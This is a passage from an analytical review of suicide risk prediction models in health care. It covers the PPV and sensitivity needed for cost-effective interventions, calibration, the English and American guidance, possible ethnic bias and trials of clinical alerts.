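| Patients who accept | 99% | 90% |
| Reduction in attempts (95% interval) | 17% (3% to 29%) | 53% (27% to 70%) |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% (7% to 37%) | 36% (23% to 60%) |
| PPV needed, attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
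| PPV needed, deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

(Ross and colleagues round the last figure to 0.2% in their summary.)

If the model has a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 95%, the calls would lower the suicide rate from 15.3 to 14.8 per 100,000 a year, at $107,000 per QALY. Therapy would lower it to 13.8, preventing three times as many deaths, but at $221,000 per QALY. Therapy is not cost-effective at this level of accuracy because the model would flag too many low-risk people for an expensive treatment.

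A rough calculation from the same inputs shows how intervening can be cost-effective at a PPV of 0.8%. Among 10,000 flagged people, about 79 would attempt suicide within a year. The calls would prevent about 13 of those attempts, 1.2 of which would have been fatal. The appointments and calls would cost $1.7 million, and preventing the attempts would save about $0.14 million in medical care, for a net cost of about $1.3 million per death prevented. At $150,000 per QALY, that is acceptable if each death prevented adds about nine years in full health, with later years counting for less.

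The required PPV depends heavily on the programme and hardly at all on how common suicide attempts are.

| Assumption changed | PPV needed for attempts, calls | PPV needed for attempts, therapy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79% | 1.65% |
| Average risk halved | 0.77% | 1.60% |
| Average risk doubled | 0.81% | 1.70% |
| Programme half as effective | 1.60% | 3.37% |
| Half of patients accept | 1.16% | 1.80% |
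| Programme costs half as much | 0.57% | 0.89% |

A clinic with fewer suicidal patients therefore needs about the same PPV as other clinics, but it needs a better model to reach it. For the calls, at 95% specificity, the required sensitivity is 34% if the average risk is halved and 8% if it is doubled.

Ross and colleagues found three published models with sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at 95% specificity. Their available PPVs were 2% to 6% for attempts and 0.1% to 0.3% for deaths. All three models could be accurate enough for the calls, and some could be accurate enough for therapy. Even the PPV of 0.2% in the earlier example would pass both tests.

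The weakest input is the effect of treatment. Most of the trials enrolled people who had come to an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt, and nobody had tested the programmes on outpatients flagged by a model. If they work half as well in that group, the required PPVs double. The simulation also leaves out staff training, the cost of installing a model and any harm from stigma. Ross and colleagues thought their results justified pilot studies, but that it was too early for any health system to adopt a particular model on a large scale.

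### The average patient flagged and the last one

PPV is an average over everyone flagged, but a decision threshold applies to the flagged patient with the lowest risk. A group can therefore have a PPV high enough to justify treatment even though many of its members have a risk too low to justify it.

The table uses the risks in the simulation to show how large the gap can be. A hypothetical model predicts everyone's true risk of a suicide attempt exactly and flags people from the highest risk down. The last column gives the cost of preventing one attempt with therapy among the people added at each step, before subtracting any savings.

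| People flagged | Average risk (PPV) | Average risk of those just added | Cost per attempt prevented among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 15.4% | 15.4% | $14,000 |
| Top 5% | 4.2% | 1.4% | $164,000 |
| Top 10% | 2.2% | 0.2% | $1,040,000 |

Therapy is worth its cost if the PPV is at least 1.65%. The top 10% of patients by predicted risk meet this threshold as a group, with a PPV of 2.2%, but the lower-risk half have an average risk of only 0.2%, and the top 1% of patients account for 70% of the group's attempts. Because the cost per person is fixed and the benefit is proportional to risk, 1.65% is also roughly the minimum individual risk at which therapy is worth its cost. Most patients between the top 1% and the top 5% probably fall below it too. A health system that checked only the group's PPV would therefore offer therapy to many people whose risk is too low to justify the cost.

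Comparisons with other areas of medicine can blur this distinction. Ross and colleagues note that American guidelines recommend bone-strengthening drugs once the annual risk of a hip fracture exceeds 0.3%, and preventive hormone treatment once the annual risk of breast cancer exceeds the same level. Whiting and Fazel cite statins, which doctors consider at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5%. These are thresholds for individual patients, and the average risk among everyone treated is higher. They should be compared with the lowest predicted risk among the patients a suicide model flags, which will be below the model's PPV if the model is calibrated.

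Many studies flag the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, a round number unrelated to any treatment. A health system could instead set the alert threshold at the break-even risk for the programme it offers, but this requires a model whose predicted risks match observed rates.

### Calibration and negative predictive value

Few researchers have checked whether suicide prediction models are calibrated. Whiting and Fazel criticize Belsher and colleagues for reporting neither calibration nor negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who don't have the outcome. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a larger review that Fazel co-wrote in 2025, covers 167 models, and developers had assessed calibration for 15 of them. Developers had corrected 41 models for class imbalance, a step that inflates predicted risks, and only one of those was later recalibrated.

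The 2025 review identifies five models that performed adequately on new patients. OxMIS, which Fazel helped to develop, predicts suicide within a year among people with severe mental illness. The other four, by Simon and colleagues, predict suicidal behaviour within 90 days of a medical visit. The review's rating is generous for the two that predict suicide death, which overestimated risk by a factor of two to four among the 0.5% of patients with the highest predictions. This may not matter when deciding whether to phone these patients, since their true risk is probably still high enough to justify a call, but it could matter when deciding whether to admit them to hospital, which needs a much higher threshold.

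The complaint about NPV is less persuasive, because when an outcome is as rare as suicide, NPV is close to 100% even for a useless model. In the example with 20 deaths per 100,000, the NPV is 99.99%, but 99.98% of the whole population survives. Whiting and Fazel argue that a high NPV would let services safely screen out people at low risk and concentrate on the rest, but half of the deaths in this example occur among people the model didn't flag.

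Whiting and Fazel also want critics to compare models with doctors, who face the same low prevalence. In a survey covering ten years in England and Wales, clinicians had judged more than three-quarters of the psychiatric patients who died by suicide to be at low or no risk when they last saw them. Whiting and Fazel take this as a sensitivity below 25%, which a model could improve on. The figure probably understates how well clinicians can identify risk, because they try to protect the patients they consider high-risk, and some survive as a result. Comparing it with a model's sensitivity also requires knowing how many survivors the clinicians judged to be at high risk.

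### Populations where everyone's risk is high

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the AUROC for suicide was 0.69, with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%. For self-harm treated in hospital, the AUROC was 0.80 in studies of this kind and 0.93 in studies that selected cases and controls separately. Prevalence alone can't raise AUROC, so the controls in the case-control studies were probably easier to tell apart from the cases. One of those studies compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy volunteers. Another meta-analysis, *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, gives a pooled AUROC of 0.84 for suicide attempts.

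Spittal and colleagues calculated the PPV of a typical model, with a positive likelihood ratio of 10, in different populations. The last column below adds the risk among people the model doesn't flag, using the study's pooled negative likelihood ratio of 0.6.

| Outcome within a year | Prevalence | Risk if flagged (PPV) | Risk if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.006% |
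| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 1.2% |
| Further self-harm after such treatment | 16% | 66% | 10% |

They conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They reply to Ross and colleagues that a model with a sensitivity below 50% misses more cases than it finds, and that many of the people missed could have benefited from treatment.

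The strength of this argument depends on the population. In primary care, the average risk is far below the break-even point, so nobody would offer therapy to everyone. Patients the model misses there are therefore no worse off than they would be without it, unless staff take the lack of a flag as reassurance, as Spittal and colleagues fear.

Their argument is much stronger for patients who have self-harmed. Even the unflagged patients have a 1.2% risk of suicide within a year, eight times the 0.15% at which therapy was worth its cost in the American simulation. If everyone should be treated, a model is of little use for choosing whom to treat, so Spittal and colleagues recommend an assessment of needs and effective aftercare for all of these patients. In 2019, Whiting and Fazel had argued that a similar proposal, to offer psychological treatment to everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm,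 was not feasible at the time. If that is still true, a ranking could help decide whom to treat first, even if a low-risk label should never exclude anyone from treatment.

### Official guidance

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets standards for the health service in England, issued its guideline on self-harm in 2022. The current version, *Self-harm* (2024), tells staff not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. It also tells them not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. Staff should instead assess what each person needs and how to keep them safe.

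In April 2025, NHS England extended this approach to mental health care generally with *Staying safe from suicide*. NHS England calls prediction tools flawed because suicidal impulses can change within minutes. That is a good reason to doubt any prediction about tonight, but a weaker objection to a 12-month risk, which can be correct on average even if nobody can predict the day. NHS England also reports that, of the patients who died while in contact with services, clinicians had judged four in five to be at low or no risk. Whiting and Fazel used almost the same figure to argue that clinicians need better tools.

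In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) criticise the evidence behind the English advice. NICE's review included only two studies, both of which compared how well different professionals judged risk, and the committee relied mainly on its own experience. One of its concerns was that services would use a low score to refuse care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that this could happen but note that nobody has tested whether it happens more often with tools than without them. They also oppose adopting models before proper trials.

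In an earlier article, *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue that critics wrongly assume every tool must sort people into risk groups. A model can instead give a probability, and clinicians can apply different thresholds to it. They cite an economic study in which using OxMIS with a 1% threshold saved money and slightly improved health among people with severe mental illness in England.

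American guidance is more open. According to Seyedsalehi and Fazel, the 2024 guideline from the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense supports screening with validated tools but treats the effects of prediction models as unknown. It also warns that models could worsen biases in health care.

A model may work better for some ethnic groups than for others, and a pooled result can hide the difference. Suppose that 90% of the people who die by suicide belong to one ethnic group, and that a model detects 54% of deaths in that group but only 14% in the other. Its overall sensitivity is still 50%. Spittal and colleagues pooled their results by outcome and study design, so we can't tell from their figures whether models work equally well for every ethnic group. A health system would have to check sensitivity, PPV and calibration separately for each group in its own patients, and with so few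 deaths, the results for small groups would be very uncertain.

### Trials of alerts

A flag can prevent a suicide only if somebody responds to it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of two ways of alerting doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers randomly assigned patients to have their doctor see either a pop-up on the screen or only an icon at the side of the chart. The trial's register entry, *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide*, gives the alert threshold as a predicted risk of 2% or more.

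The trial included 561 neurology patients. Doctors decided to screen for suicide risk in 42% of cases with the pop-up and 4% with the icon (Physician's Weekly, *Interruptive clinical decision support prompts more suicide risk assessments*, 2025). The model had flagged the patients in both groups, so the trial compared two alerts and couldn't show whether using the model prevents suicide attempts. Doctors decided against screening more than half the time even with the pop-up, which casts doubt on the assumption in Ross and colleagues' simulation that every flagged patient gets an evaluation.

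*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial in three American health systems that should provide more direct evidence. At present, staff usually begin with a questionnaire that covers thoughts of death or self-harm, and the process may end there if a patient skips that question or denies having such thoughts. The trial adds a risk model to this process. Clinics start using the model at different times, in random order, and the trial compares the rate of suicide attempts with the rate under usual care.
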